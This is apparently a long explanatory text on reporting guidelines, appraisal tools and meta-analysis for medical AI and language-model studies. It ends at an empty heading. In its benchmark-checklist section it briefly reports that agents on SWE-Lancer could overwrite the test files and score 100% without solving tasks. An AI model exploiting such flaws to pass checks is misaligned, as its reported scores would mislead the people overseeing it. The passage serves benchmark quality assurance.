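An alarm that is accurate on stored records may still not help anyone if nurses are busy, distrust it or don't know what to do when it sounds. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) presents DECIDE-AI, which covers small studies in which an AI system first influences the care of real patients. It has 17 AI-specific items, with 28 subitems, and 10 general items. The Delphi process used to develop it had 123 participants in the first round and 138 in the second.

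DECIDE-AI treats the people who use the system as study participants, alongside the patients. Authors must report how they recruited and trained the users, how often the users worked with the system, and when and why they departed from its recommendations. In the sepsis study, nurses might ignore alarms for patients who have just had surgery, because surgery often causes fever and a fast pulse. This would be useful to know before a trial, because it suggests that either the model is flawed or the nurses need better training.

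Authors must also report any evaluation of learning curves, which show how users' performance changes with experience. Nurses may get better at telling which alarms matter, or they may respond less often after eleven false alarms for every real one. An average over two months would hide either pattern. A large trial may underestimate what the alarm can do if it starts while nurses are still learning, and overestimate the lasting benefit if it ends before they tire of the alarm.

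The safety items cover errors by the software, the equipment and the users. Authors report the rate and apparent cause of significant errors, whether anyone could correct them, and any harm to patients, including indirect harm. For example, a false alarm might lead to unnecessary antibiotics, and the absence of an alarm might keep a nurse from checking on a patient.

Changes to the system are acceptable at this stage as long as authors report them. Suppose the alarm sounds 400 times in the first month and nurses act on 120 of the alarms (30%). The team then raises the threshold, and in the second month nurses act on 70 of 100 alarms (70%). The overall figure of 38% doesn't describe either version. DECIDE-AI requires the date of each change, the reason for it and any difference in outcomes that followed. With these facts, a reader can see that the second month is a better guide to the version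 that will go into a trial, though they don't prove that the new threshold caused the improvement, because the nurses also had another month of experience.

Vasey and colleagues compare this stage in part to phase 1 and 2 drug trials, in which investigators check a drug's safety in small groups before testing it in large ones. The comparison is inexact because a drug, unlike the alarm, has a fixed formula and works much the same whichever nurse gives it. Surgery is a closer comparison because surgeons modify a new operation as they learn, and the result depends on who performs it. DECIDE-AI therefore borrows ideas from an existing framework for surgical innovation.

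The experts left out users' trust in the system and the interpretability of its output, which seem like obvious items to include, because nobody had an accepted way to measure either. Vasey and colleagues acknowledge that a consensus process tends to be conservative in this way. A comparison group is optional because a study this small usually can't show whether the system improves patients' health. The two-ward study could show that nurses ignore the sepsis alarm, but finding out whether the alarm saves lives would take a much larger trial.

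### What authors report in practice

In *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues (2026) checked 53 studies of models that predict outcomes for COVID-19 patients. They assessed 22 machine-learning studies against TRIPOD+AI and 31 studies of conventional models against the 2015 TRIPOD checklist. On average, the machine-learning studies met 28.4% of the applicable items and the conventional studies met 38.1%. None of the 53 studies fully reported how the researchers chose the sample size. Only two of the machine-learning studies adequately described how they handled missing data, and only one gave enough detail for others to use its model.

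All the studies were published before TRIPOD+AI, so the audit provides a baseline but no evidence of whether the guideline works. The gap between the two groups is also hard to interpret, because the newer checklist requires more. But the 2015 version already covered sample size and missing data, so the lack of a guideline for AI doesn't excuse those omissions.

Adherence scores also depend heavily on the assessor. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction*, a review of 28 studies, found that adherence to TRIPOD+AI averaged 60%. Its assessors judged that every study satisfied the item on the abstract, whereas Partheniadis and colleagues judged that none of theirs did. The abstracts themselves are unlikely to differ that much, so the two teams probably applied different standards.

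A comparison over time with a single assessor avoids this problem. Singh (2025), in *Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality of Artificial Intelligence Prediction*, scored 522 abstracts on AI models in orthopaedics, 214 from the 18 months before TRIPOD+AI and 308 from the 18 months after. Before TRIPOD+AI, 18.7% of abstracts gave confidence intervals or a similar measure of precision for the model's performance, compared with 16.6% after. The 95% interval for the change, calculated from these counts, runs from a fall of roughly 9 percentage points to a rise of 5, which rules out a large early improvement. The share that gave both the number of patients and the number of outcomes rose from 32.7% to 39.9%, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

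Singh points out that many authors in the later group had planned or submitted their papers before the guideline existed. The study also covers only abstracts, so the missing details may be in the full papers. It is therefore too early to say that TRIPOD+AI has failed, but publishing it did not quickly change what orthopaedic researchers put in their abstracts.

The main audit for DECIDE-AI is *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* (Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues, 2025), which covers 19 studies of AI systems for detecting glaucoma, an eye disease that damages the optic nerve. On average, the papers reported 84.7% of the general items but only 30.3% of the AI-specific items. None reported how users learned to work with the system, how easy it was to use, or how the researchers identified its errors.

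This poor result may reflect the choice of studies more than the quality of their reporting. Many of the papers appeared before DECIDE-AI. More importantly, Leonard-Hawkhead and colleagues counted a study as an early clinical evaluation if patients had given informed consent, but patients also consent to the use of their scans in studies where no clinician sees the software's output. One of the 19 papers, for instance, is titled "Comparison of different machine learning classifiers for glaucoma diagnosis". If no clinician used the system, there was no learning curve to report, and STARD-AI would have been a fairer test.

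### Too many guidelines

Researchers can choose from many reporting guidelines for AI studies. *Ethical, legal, and social issues (ELSI) and reporting guidelines of AI research* lists eight for medical AI from 2020 to 2023, three of them for studies of diagnostic accuracy. STARD-AI has since become the fourth for such studies. A later review, *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines*, lists at least 27 entries in its table, although a few, such as PROBAST+AI, are tools for judging studies rather than reporting them.

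The sepsis team would need five guidelines to take its alarm from first model to finished trial: TRIPOD+AI, STARD-AI, DECIDE-AI, SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI. Each covers a different paper, so no single paper has to meet all five. The papers also address different questions. For example, the team can't report its users' learning curve until the model has users.

The criticism is stronger where guidelines cover the same study. TRIPOD+AI applies to diagnostic models as well as to forecasts, so a paper that builds a sepsis detector and measures its accuracy could fall under either TRIPOD+AI or STARD-AI. Sounderajah and colleagues suggest using TRIPOD+AI if the paper is mainly about developing or testing a model that gives each person a probability of developing a condition. That is sensible advice, but two careful authors could still disagree about which guideline applies to their paper.

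Checklists are getting longer too. TRIPOD had 37 subitems in 2015 and now has 52, and the *Mapping* review warns that the length of STARD-AI may discourage people from using it. During the development of DECIDE-AI, several experts objected that nobody could fit everything it covers into one paper. Vasey and colleagues reply that authors don't have to carry out every evaluation on the list. Those who did not study learning curves, for example, can say so and explain why. Authors can also cite an earlier paper or the protocol for details already in print, so the sepsis team would need to describe its training data in full only once.

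Fewer guidelines would help authors choose, but probably wouldn't fix most of the omissions in the COVID-19 studies. Those authors had one well-established checklist for prediction models, but they reported following it in only 16 of the 53 papers. Only four of the papers appeared in journals that recommended it.

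## TRIPOD-LLM, CHART and REFINE: language models in health care

The sepsis team built its own model for one task, from records it had chosen. Most researchers who study language models in health care instead test a general product that a company trained on undisclosed text. The same product can answer a question about kidney stones or summarise a discharge letter, and anyone can test it in an afternoon. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) found 4,609 peer-reviewed studies between January 2022 and September 2025. Three guidelines, TRIPOD-LLM, CHART and REFINE, address problems in these studies that the older checklists barely cover.

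### What changes with a language model

A language model writes one word or piece of a word at a time. It gives each candidate a probability and usually draws one at random, so the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely words. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 50 questions correctly. It will get 40 right on average, but could easily get 37 or 43 in a single run. Researchers who run the set five times and report only the best run can expect a score of about 43, or 86%.

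Because vendors can update these products without a public record, authors also need to give the date they asked their questions. Readers may then be able to work out which version was tested.

The test questions may also be in the training data, a problem researchers call contamination. Outsiders can rarely see those data, but they can check whether the questions became public before the training data's cutoff date.

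Finally, the prompt is part of the method. In *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology*, Unger, Soffer and colleagues (2025) reviewed two studies that measured how hard ChatGPT's advice on kidney stones was to read. One found a fifth- to seventh-grade reading level, and the other found about grade 14, which is university level. Both teams tried telling the model to write for sixth-graders, which helped somewhat. The difference could come from the prompts, the questions or the version of ChatGPT, so readers need to know all three to identify the cause.

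### TRIPOD-LLM and its modules

*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) extends TRIPOD+AI beyond prediction to any health study that develops, tunes or evaluates a language model. It has 19 main items and 50 subitems; 14 of the main items and 32 of the subitems apply to every study.

The other items depend on the research design and the task. The four designs are building a new model, developing methods such as prompting techniques, evaluating an existing model, and evaluating a model as part of clinical care. The tasks include classifying text, answering questions at length, summarising, translating and forecasting outcomes. A study can have more than one design or task. Authors select their designs and tasks on a website, which then shows only the items they need.

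For example, a team that tests an existing model on discharge letters can skip the items on the model's architecture and training, but must describe how it processed the letters before the model summarised them. If the team later tries the model on a ward, it must also say where to find the protocol, whether it registered the study and whether patients helped to plan it.

The modules leave some odd gaps. Researchers who test a model on stored exam questions don't have to say whether they registered the study, even though they can easily rerun the test and report only the result they like. The item on temperature and similar settings doesn't apply to a study classed only as an evaluation in clinical care, where a different setting could change the advice a patient gets.

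TRIPOD-LLM is more useful for assessing contamination. It calls for the dates of the oldest and newest text in both the development and test data, and the date the model's training ended. If a vendor keeps these details secret, authors should say that they are unavailable.

Gallifant and colleagues worked quickly because the field was moving quickly. They invited 56 people to a single survey round, and 26 completed it, at least 14 of them from North America. They acknowledge that this may have limited the range of views. They describe the guideline as a living document. A panel reviews it every three months and can reword, merge, split or retire items. Authors should therefore cite the version they used, because an auditor might otherwise mark a paper down for omitting an item added after it was written.

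### CHART and studies of health advice

CHART (Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool) is for studies in which researchers put health questions to a chatbot and judge its answers. Its developers began by reviewing what 137 such studies reported, in *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (Huo, Boyle and colleagues, 2025). In 99.3% of the studies, the researchers tested closed models, whose internal workings the vendor keeps private, and gave too little information to identify the model. Only 39.4% gave the date of their queries, and about 65% decided subjectively what counted as a good answer.

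Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025) invited 1,043 people to a Delphi process for *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*, and 531 took part in both rounds. A panel of 48, including four patient partners, settled the final 12 items and 39 subitems over 12 hours of meetings. Groups of five authors also tried the draft on ten published studies.

A typical methods section might say:

> We asked ChatGPT 50 questions about kidney stones.

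Here is an invented version that would satisfy CHART's items on methods:

> We tested ChatGPT running GPT-5 (released on 7 August 2025), an unmodified, closed-source base model described in OpenAI's published report. We used the public website in Leeds, UK, from 6 to 8 October 2025. Two urologists and two patients wrote 50 questions based on calls to a hospital clinic. They tried the wording on ten other questions and revised it once. We entered each question three times, always in a new chat, and kept every answer. Three other urologists marked each answer as correct or incorrect against the European Association of Urology's guideline, and noted any advice that could cause harm. They knew ChatGPT had written the answers. No patients took part in the marking. We report the percentage of correct answers with a 95% interval, the agreement among the urologists, and how often all three answers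 to a question got the same mark. We chose 50 questions so that the interval would extend no more than about 14 percentage points either side. The supplement contains the protocol, both versions of the prompts, all 150 answers and the marks.

Readers can now see that there are 150 answers and check that the authors did not keep only the best 50. They can also see a weakness, because urologists who know that a machine wrote the answers may grade them more harshly or more generously. CHART requires authors to say whether the graders knew which chatbot they were assessing, but a study with unblinded graders can still comply.

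The questions in this example came from private phone calls, so they were probably not in the model's training data. CHART has no item on contamination, so the authors could have copied the questions from a public website with model answers and still followed CHART without mentioning the risk. CHART also has no specific item on the temperature of an unmodified model.

The CHART checklist leaves authors some room for evasion. In one completed checklist, *Appendix A. CHART Checklist and Methodological Diagram*, the authors entered "N/A" beside the instruction to provide a protocol. Any study can have a protocol, so readers can't tell whether these authors wrote one. TRIPOD-LLM's wording is better because, where its protocol item applies, authors must say where to find the protocol or state that they did not prepare one.

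### REFINE and the control of randomness

*Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of systems, including models that read medical images. Its 44 items fall into six sections: model specification, prompt design, stochasticity control, dataset integrity, output evaluation and implementation.

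REFINE's section on stochasticity, the randomness in a model's output, has three items. Under these, authors report the generation settings, who entered the prompts and how many attempts they made, and how they chose the final output. They may have taken the first answer, let a radiologist pick the best one, or used the answer that most runs agreed on. These methods can give very different results. If a model gives the right diagnosis in 40% of runs, an expert who already knows the diagnosis and can choose from five independent runs will find a correct answer 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵). A later item covers the results of repeating identical prompts.

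The table compares the three guidelines on six points.

| | TRIPOD-LLM | CHART | REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model identity | Name, version and last training date | Name and version of model and chatbot, date of release or last update, open or closed, modified or not | Name, developer, version, release date and end of training data |
| Date of query | For closed models, in evaluation studies | Day, month and year, with city and country | Only if the model has no official release date |
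| Prompts | How authors designed and chose them, and from what data | Sources, authors, development and the prompts themselves | Version history, strategy, full content and whether the chatbot remembered earlier messages |
| Repeated runs | Consistency of outputs and settings, for most designs | Any test of reproducibility, use of separate chats, and all outputs | Settings, number of attempts, choice of output and results of repeats |
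| Contamination | Dates of the text used in development and testing | No item | Release date of test data, and separation of training and test data |
| Graders | Qualifications, instructions, demographics and agreement | Number, characteristics, blinding and any patient involvement | Number, role, experience, training and agreement |

REFINE is the most thorough of the three on randomness but weak on the date of the query. A release date is enough for a model that stays fixed, but not for one used through a website, where the vendor may change its hidden instructions every week.

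The 54-member panel was also rather narrow, as about two-thirds of the whole development group specialised in AI for radiology. Mese and colleagues acknowledge this, and they did not test the checklist on outside users before release. All 39 draft items won enough support to stay in the first round, and all nine new proposals did in the second, so the Delphi process did little to separate essential items from merely useful ones.

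### What the audits found

Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, checked 246 radiology studies published between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the end of 2024. They drew their criteria from TRIPOD-LLM and from MI-CLEAR-LLM, a short checklist for studies of accuracy.

| Information in the paper | Share of 246 studies |
|---|---|
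| Name of the model | 100% |
| Full prompts | 41.1% |
| Date of access | 35.8% |
| Exact version | 27.6% |
| Number of attempts | 22.8% |
| Temperature or similar settings | 16.7% |

Another 26% of the studies provided none of their prompts. Only 51 studies reported repeating their queries, and 28 of these measured how well the answers agreed. Contamination was a serious possibility in many of the studies. Of the 109 that tested models on radiology cases, 71 used public collections, and none of the 71 studies reworded the cases.

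Suh and colleagues also compared papers published before and after 25 July 2024, when TRIPOD-LLM first appeared online. The share with full prompts fell from 51.6% to 30.3%. The guideline is unlikely to have caused this, since authors had probably submitted many of the later papers before it existed. Much of the fall came from more papers giving examples of prompts instead of the full set. The share that gave at least some prompts fell only from 77% to 70%. None of the other reporting items on models, prompts or repeated runs changed significantly, and the later group covers only five months, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether TRIPOD-LLM works.

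Unger and colleagues' review of kidney medicine provides another baseline. They searched for studies four days before TRIPOD-LLM appeared and then used it to assess the 23 they found. Most of the studies described their background and aims adequately, but many left out details of the data, the model and the prompts, and few shared code or considered bias.

One of the 23 studies shows why the items on graders matter. It compared how ChatGPT and practising urologists answered 61 questions from 12 patients with kidney stones. Graders rated ChatGPT higher on accuracy, empathy, completeness and practicality. However, their agreement with each other was statistically significant only for empathy, and even there it was slight (0.163 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Without this measure of agreement, readers could not tell that other urologists might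 have rated accuracy differently.

Reporting looks no better in newer work in one small area. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* covers eight studies, none of which gave its prompts in full and only one of which cited TRIPOD-LLM.

Fuller reporting would not make the tests more realistic. *Large language models in healthcare quality management* summarises a review of 519 evaluations of language models in health care, which found that only 5% used data from real patient care. A researcher can follow every item in TRIPOD-LLM while testing a model on exam questions, but a hospital would not learn from the results how well the model works on its patients' messy records.

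### Which checklist for which study

A study of a chatbot's advice on kidney stones could fall under all three guidelines. TRIPOD-LLM lists conversational agents among its tasks, CHART deals almost entirely with them, and REFINE covers language models throughout medicine. Mese and colleagues understate the overlap by describing TRIPOD-LLM as a guideline for diagnostic and prognostic prediction, when it also covers tasks such as translation and summarising.

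CHART is the natural choice for this study because it covers the dates, separate chats, full answers and blinding that matter most when people type questions into a website. The paper should also include the model's settings, if known, and whether the questions were public before the model's training data ended. TRIPOD-LLM suits studies that build or tune a language model, or test one on other text tasks, such as extracting diagnoses from notes. REFINE makes most sense for models that interpret images, but its section on randomness is also useful for any study that samples several answers.

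CHART does not cover randomised trials or studies that follow patients over time. For these, Huo and colleagues advise combining it with the guideline for the study's design, such as CONSORT. Mese and colleagues similarly suggest using CONSORT-AI to report a trial's design and REFINE to report the language model in it.

Narrower checklists are also becoming more common. *ELEVATE-GenAI*, by Fleurence, Dawoud and colleagues, sets out ten domains for health economics and outcomes research that uses language models, for instance to screen papers for a literature review or to help build an economic model. A separate guideline is fairly well justified here, because the language model is one of the researchers' tools and may not be the subject of the study. Its developers have so far illustrated it on two published studies, and they say it needs further testing.

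The case for *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues, 2026) is weaker. A Moscow research centre developed its 24 items for studies of medical summaries with a panel of 11 specialists. Khoruzhaya and colleagues argue that it is the only standard to deal properly with invented facts in summaries, how experts write the reference summaries, and the use of one language model to grade another. Those are real problems, and the instructions on reference summaries would help. But under TRIPOD-LLM, authors should already report the types of error in generated summaries, and under REFINE they should report the rate of invented facts. REFINE also mentions grading by language models. TRIPOD-LLM has a module for summarising and a panel that meets every three months to consider new items, so adding the missing details there would spare authors from completing another form.

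## Judging and pooling studies of AI performance

A reviewer who has gathered the published studies of an AI system must decide how far to trust each result and whether to combine the results into one figure. Complete reports make these decisions easier, but the reviewer still has to make them. Medical researchers judge studies with appraisal tools, which are sets of questions about the ways a study can go wrong. They combine results with meta-analysis, the statistics of averaging results across studies.

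### PROBAST+AI

PROBAST (Prediction model Risk Of Bias ASsessment Tool) is the usual tool for appraising clinical prediction models, whose reporting TRIPOD+AI covers. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) updates the 2019 version to deal with machine learning as well as regression. It has 34 "signalling questions" in four domains: participants and data sources, predictors (the model's inputs), outcome, and analysis. Sixteen questions cover how researchers built the model and 18 cover how they tested it. The questions in the first three domains are the same in both sets.

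The split matters because researchers build a model once but may test it many times. A badly built model, for example one based on too few patients, will probably predict badly, whereas a bad test gives a wrong estimate of how well the model predicts. An excellent test can therefore correctly show that a model is poor. For this reason, Moons and colleagues use "quality" when judging how a model was built and "risk of bias" when judging how it was tested.

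The assessor answers each question with yes, probably yes, probably no, no, no information or not applicable, and "yes" is always the reassuring answer. The assessor then rates each domain as low, high or unclear. A single "no" doesn't settle the rating, because the assessor still has to judge whether the flaw could have changed the result. *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*, a review that used the tool, rated a study's overall risk as low if every domain was low and as high if any domain was high.

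Suppose researchers build a model to predict which patients with pneumonia will die within 30 days of reaching hospital. They take records of all 3,000 adults admitted with pneumonia over three years and drop 700 patients who lack a blood test. Only 200 of the remaining 2,300 patients died, so the researchers copy those patients' records until deaths make up half the data. They then put a random fifth of the records in a test set and report a c statistic of 0.93 on it. An assessor might judge this evaluation as follows.

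| Domain | What the assessor finds | Risk of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Participants and data sources | Every adult with pneumonia was eligible | Low |
| Predictors | Staff measured them on arrival, in the same way for everyone | Low |
| Outcome | Staff who recorded deaths could see the patients' other data | Low |
| Analysis | Patients dropped, deaths copied before the split, no calibration | High |

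The outcome domain includes a question about whether staff assessed the outcome without knowing the predictors. The answer here is no, but knowing a patient's pulse can't change whether he died, so the assessor can still rate the domain as having a low risk of bias. If the outcome had been a doctor's opinion that the pneumonia was severe, the same answer could justify a rating of high risk.

The analysis is at high risk of bias because each death appears about ten times in the data. Almost every death in the test set is therefore also in the training set, and the model can score well by recognising it. One high-risk domain makes the whole test high risk. The true c statistic is probably well below 0.93. The assessor would also be highly concerned about how the researchers built the model, because they did not recalibrate it after copying the deaths.

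Suppose a second team tries the same model on 5,000 patients at another hospital, handles the missing blood tests properly and gets a c statistic of 0.71. This test could be rated at low risk of bias, which would mean that readers can believe the 0.71, but not that the model is any better.

Reviewers don't always use the tool as its developers intended. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis* describes a stricter rule, under which any "no" or "probably no" makes the domain high risk. That rule is easier to apply consistently, but it would also mark down the second pneumonia study if staff at that hospital could see patients' records when they registered deaths. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* kept the older PROBAST, partly because so many papers left out details, such as how they handled leakage, that the new ratings would mostly have reflected poor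 reporting. The answer "no information" and the rating "unclear" are meant to distinguish missing information from proven error. But a review that rates nearly every study "unclear" doesn't help a doctor much, and only better reporting can fix that.

### QUADAS and the accuracy of diagnostic tests

Reviewers have mostly used QUADAS-2 (Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies) to judge studies that compare a test with a reference standard, such as the sepsis alarm with the specialists' diagnoses. It covers how researchers selected patients, how they carried out and interpreted the test, how they established the true diagnosis, and whether every patient received both the test and the reference standard within a reasonable time of each other. QUADAS-2 has no questions on problems specific to AI, such as overlap between the training and test images, so another group set out to write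 QUADAS-AI.

*Quadas-3* (2026), the new version of the general tool, replaces the domain on flow and timing with one on analysis. It has reviewers describe an ideal trial to compare each study against, and rate each accuracy estimate separately instead of the study as a whole. Separate ratings suit AI research well because a paper may test six models on two sets of scans, one public since 2015 and the other newly collected from a hospital, and the risk of bias is different for the two sets.

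### A checklist for benchmarks

Researchers who test general-purpose models have no appraisal tool as well established as these. A good candidate is the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu, Jin and colleagues presented in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025). It covers benchmarks in which a model works as an agent, using tools over many steps to complete tasks such as fixing a bug or changing a flight booking. Zhu and colleagues based it on 17 widely used benchmarks, known faults in them, and their own experience of building benchmarks.

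The checklist has three parts. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. The assessor checks, for example, that agents can't reach the answers and that nothing is left over from the previous task. Outcome validity means that an attempt is scored as successful if and only if it succeeded. The checks for this depend on the scoring method. If a language model grades the answers, for example, the benchmark's developers should have evidence that it agrees with human graders. The third part covers reporting, including statistical uncertainty, comparison with simple baselines and the likely effect of any flaws the developers could not remove.

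Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and none met every reporting item. The table lists some of the faults.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Some requests are impossible, and doing nothing counts as handling them correctly | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the files used to test their work | An agent can score 100% without solving a task |
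| KernelBench | Tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or layout in memory | Scores about 31 points too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed after release and broke 13 of 46 tasks | One leading agent's score 28 points too low |

The first fault is enough to reverse a ranking, because an agent based on GPT-4o scored only 35% on the same airline tasks.

The checklist improves on its medical counterparts in that its users can test how much a flaw changed the result. An assessor using PROBAST+AI usually has to guess, because the study is hard to rerun. Zhu and colleagues could build an agent that did nothing and see what it scored. They also repaired CVE-Bench, a benchmark of hacking skills that had given credit for one kind of attack whenever a certain command appeared in the database's log, even if the database had not executed it. The mistake had inflated scores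 by 32.5 points.

The checklist's scoring is less convincing. Each item gets one point or none, and the assessor averages the points within each part. SWE-Lancer could get a high average even if its results were meaningless, because a single failed item lets agents cheat on every task. PROBAST+AI handles this better by letting one serious flaw decide the rating. The checklist also covers the benchmark, not the particular study that uses it. If a developer ran a flawless benchmark twenty times and published only the best run, the checks on task and outcome validity would not detect it. An appraisal tool for benchmark studies would need further questions on how the evaluators chose the runs, the prompts and the models they compared.

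### Averaging three studies

A systematic review starts from a written search strategy and fixed rules about which studies to include, so that others can repeat it. The reviewers extract the results, appraise each study and, if the studies are similar enough, pool the results.

Suppose three studies each test a model on 100 diagnostic cases and find accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%. The uncertainty due to chance in each result can be measured by its variance, v = p(1 − p)/n, where p is the accuracy and n is the number of cases. The variances are 0.0024, 0.0021 and 0.0016.

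A fixed-effect analysis assumes that all three studies are measuring the same true accuracy and differ only by chance. Each study gets a weight of 1/v, so the more precise ones count for more. The weights are about 417, 476 and 625, and the weighted average is 71.4%, with a 95% interval from 66.3% to 76.4%. (It is above 70% because the formula treats an accuracy of 80% as more precise than one of 60%. Reviewers often transform percentages first to avoid this.)

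But the top and bottom results are 20 points apart, more than three times the standard error of the difference. The studies probably had different true accuracies, perhaps because one team chose harder cases. A random-effects analysis allows for this by estimating τ², the variance of the true accuracies between studies, and giving each study a weight of

1/(v + τ²).

A common estimation method gives τ² ≈ 0.0082 here, so the estimated standard deviation of the true accuracies is about 9 points. The weights become nearly equal (95, 97 and 102). The average changes little, to 70.3%, but the interval widens to 58.8–81.7%.

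I² is the share of the variation between results that goes beyond chance. It is calculated from Q, the sum of the squared distances of the results from the fixed-effect average, each multiplied by the study's weight. Here Q is 10.1. Chance alone would give a Q of about 2, the number of studies minus one, so I² = (10.1 − 2)/10.1, or 80%.

I² is the share of the variation in results that chance doesn't explain, though people often take it for a measure of how far apart the results are. If the three studies had used 1,000 cases each and found the same 60%, 70% and 80%, I² would be 98%, because chance would explain less of the same spread. A hospital that wants to know what to expect should look at τ, the standard deviation of true accuracy across settings. With a τ of 9 points around a mean of 70%, the true accuracy in a new setting could easily be anywhere from about 53% to 88%.

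### Why sensitivity and specificity go together

Raising a diagnostic test's threshold lowers its sensitivity and raises its specificity. The sepsis alarm had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90% at a low threshold, and 70% and 98% at a high one. Suppose two hospitals each publish one of these results, and a reviewer averages the sensitivities and specificities separately, getting 80% and 94%. If the alarm's risk scores follow ordinary bell curves, a threshold that gives 80% sensitivity would give a specificity of about 96%, so the reviewer's averages describe an alarm slightly worse than the one both hospitals used.

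Reviewers pool sensitivity and specificity in a single "bivariate" model, which allows for studies with higher sensitivity to have lower specificity. They can then plot the pooled estimate as a point inside the region where a new study's result would probably fall, as *Diagnosis of Oral Cancer With Deep Learning* does.

Comparing software with doctors requires the same care. *Performance of image-based deep learning models for aortic dissection segmentation and diagnosis* covers scans for a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. In four studies that included clinicians, the models had a pooled sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 89%, against 79% and 92% for the clinicians. Sensitivity alone may exaggerate the models' advantage, because part of the gap may reflect clinicians being less willing to call a doubtful scan positive. The models also had a higher diagnostic odds ratio, which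 combines sensitivity and specificity (117 against 42), but the intervals overlap, so these four studies can't establish whether the models are better.

*A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases* (Liu, Faes and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known comparison of this kind, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It reviewed studies of medical images published from 2012 to mid-2019 and extracted data from 82 of them, but the comparison with professionals used only 14. The software had a sensitivity of 87.0% and a specificity of 92.5%, and the professionals had 86.4% and 90.5%. The review's conclusions were cautious because so few of the studies were good enough to use, but newspapers and trade magazines reported that AI was equal to doctors. The review's first author, Xiaoxuan Liu, later led the work on CONSORT-AI.

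### Eighty-three studies of generative AI

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison between generative AI* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2025) pooled 83 studies, published between June 2018 and June 2024, in which a generative model tried to diagnose patients or written cases. GPT-4 appeared in 54 studies and GPT-3.5 in 40. The models were right 52.1% of the time on average (95% interval 47.0% to 57.1%).

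Seventeen of the studies also tested physicians. Experts were 15.8 percentage points more accurate than the models (4.4 to 27.1). Trainees and residents, classed as non-experts, were 0.6 points more accurate (−14.5 to 15.7). Takita and colleagues describe the models as comparable to non-experts, but that interval is consistent with either side being better by a wide margin. The analysis adjusted for medical specialty and type of task, but not for how hard the cases were. An average accuracy means little without that adjustment, because the same model might get 90% on common complaints and 30% on cases that journals publish because they were hard to diagnose.

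Using a modified version of the original PROBAST, the reviewers rated 76% of the studies at high risk of bias. They found no significant difference in results between these and the low-risk studies, and concluded that the poor ratings did not substantially affect their findings. But the main reasons for a high rating were that test sets were small and that no one could know whether the cases were in the model's training data. A small test set makes a result imprecise without biasing it, and Moons and colleagues warn against confusing imprecision with bias. Some studies used as few as six cases, and a model that gets three out of six right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 12% to 88%. If many of the high-risk studies were merely small, that could explain why their results didn't differ on average, and the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of contamination.

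Missing details about prompts also limited the analysis. *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries* points out that most of the 83 studies did not report their prompts in a standard way, so nobody could separate the results by how researchers had asked the question. When a paper gave results for several prompts, Takita and colleagues averaged them.

### People working with AI

Meta-analysts can also pool experiments that measure performance in different units. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments, published from January 2020 to June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The tasks ranged from spotting fake hotel reviews to classifying pictures of birds. The paper put the results on one scale using Hedges' g, the difference between two average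 scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples.

Many experiments had several conditions or measures, so they produced several results from the same people. Treating these results as separate studies would count an experiment with ten results ten times. Vaccaro and colleagues used a three-level model, which separates chance error, variation among results from the same experiment, and variation between experiments.

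People working with AI usually did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.74), but on average they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07).

For that second comparison I² was 97.7%, and the average combines results that point in opposite directions. Adding the AI system helped when people alone were better than the system alone (g = 0.46), and adding people hurt when the system alone was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments with the same design, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI system 73% and the two together 90%. On hotel reviews, the figures were 55%, 73% and 69%. A plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to ignore the AI system.

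A pooled average also depends on how researchers designed the studies it summarises. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the analysis and found that only ten had conditions in which participants learned whether their answers were right. Without such feedback, participants had little chance to learn when to trust the system. When the system explained its answers but participants got no feedback, human–AI combinations did worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.31). When participants got both explanations and feedback, combinations tended to do better than that partner (g = 0.30), though the interval for this estimate included zero. None of the experiments randomised feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. Still, the overall figure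 of −0.23 partly reflects how psychologists and computer scientists usually set up such experiments, and a hospital that tells its doctors how their cases turned out might get a different result.

### Mixed metrics

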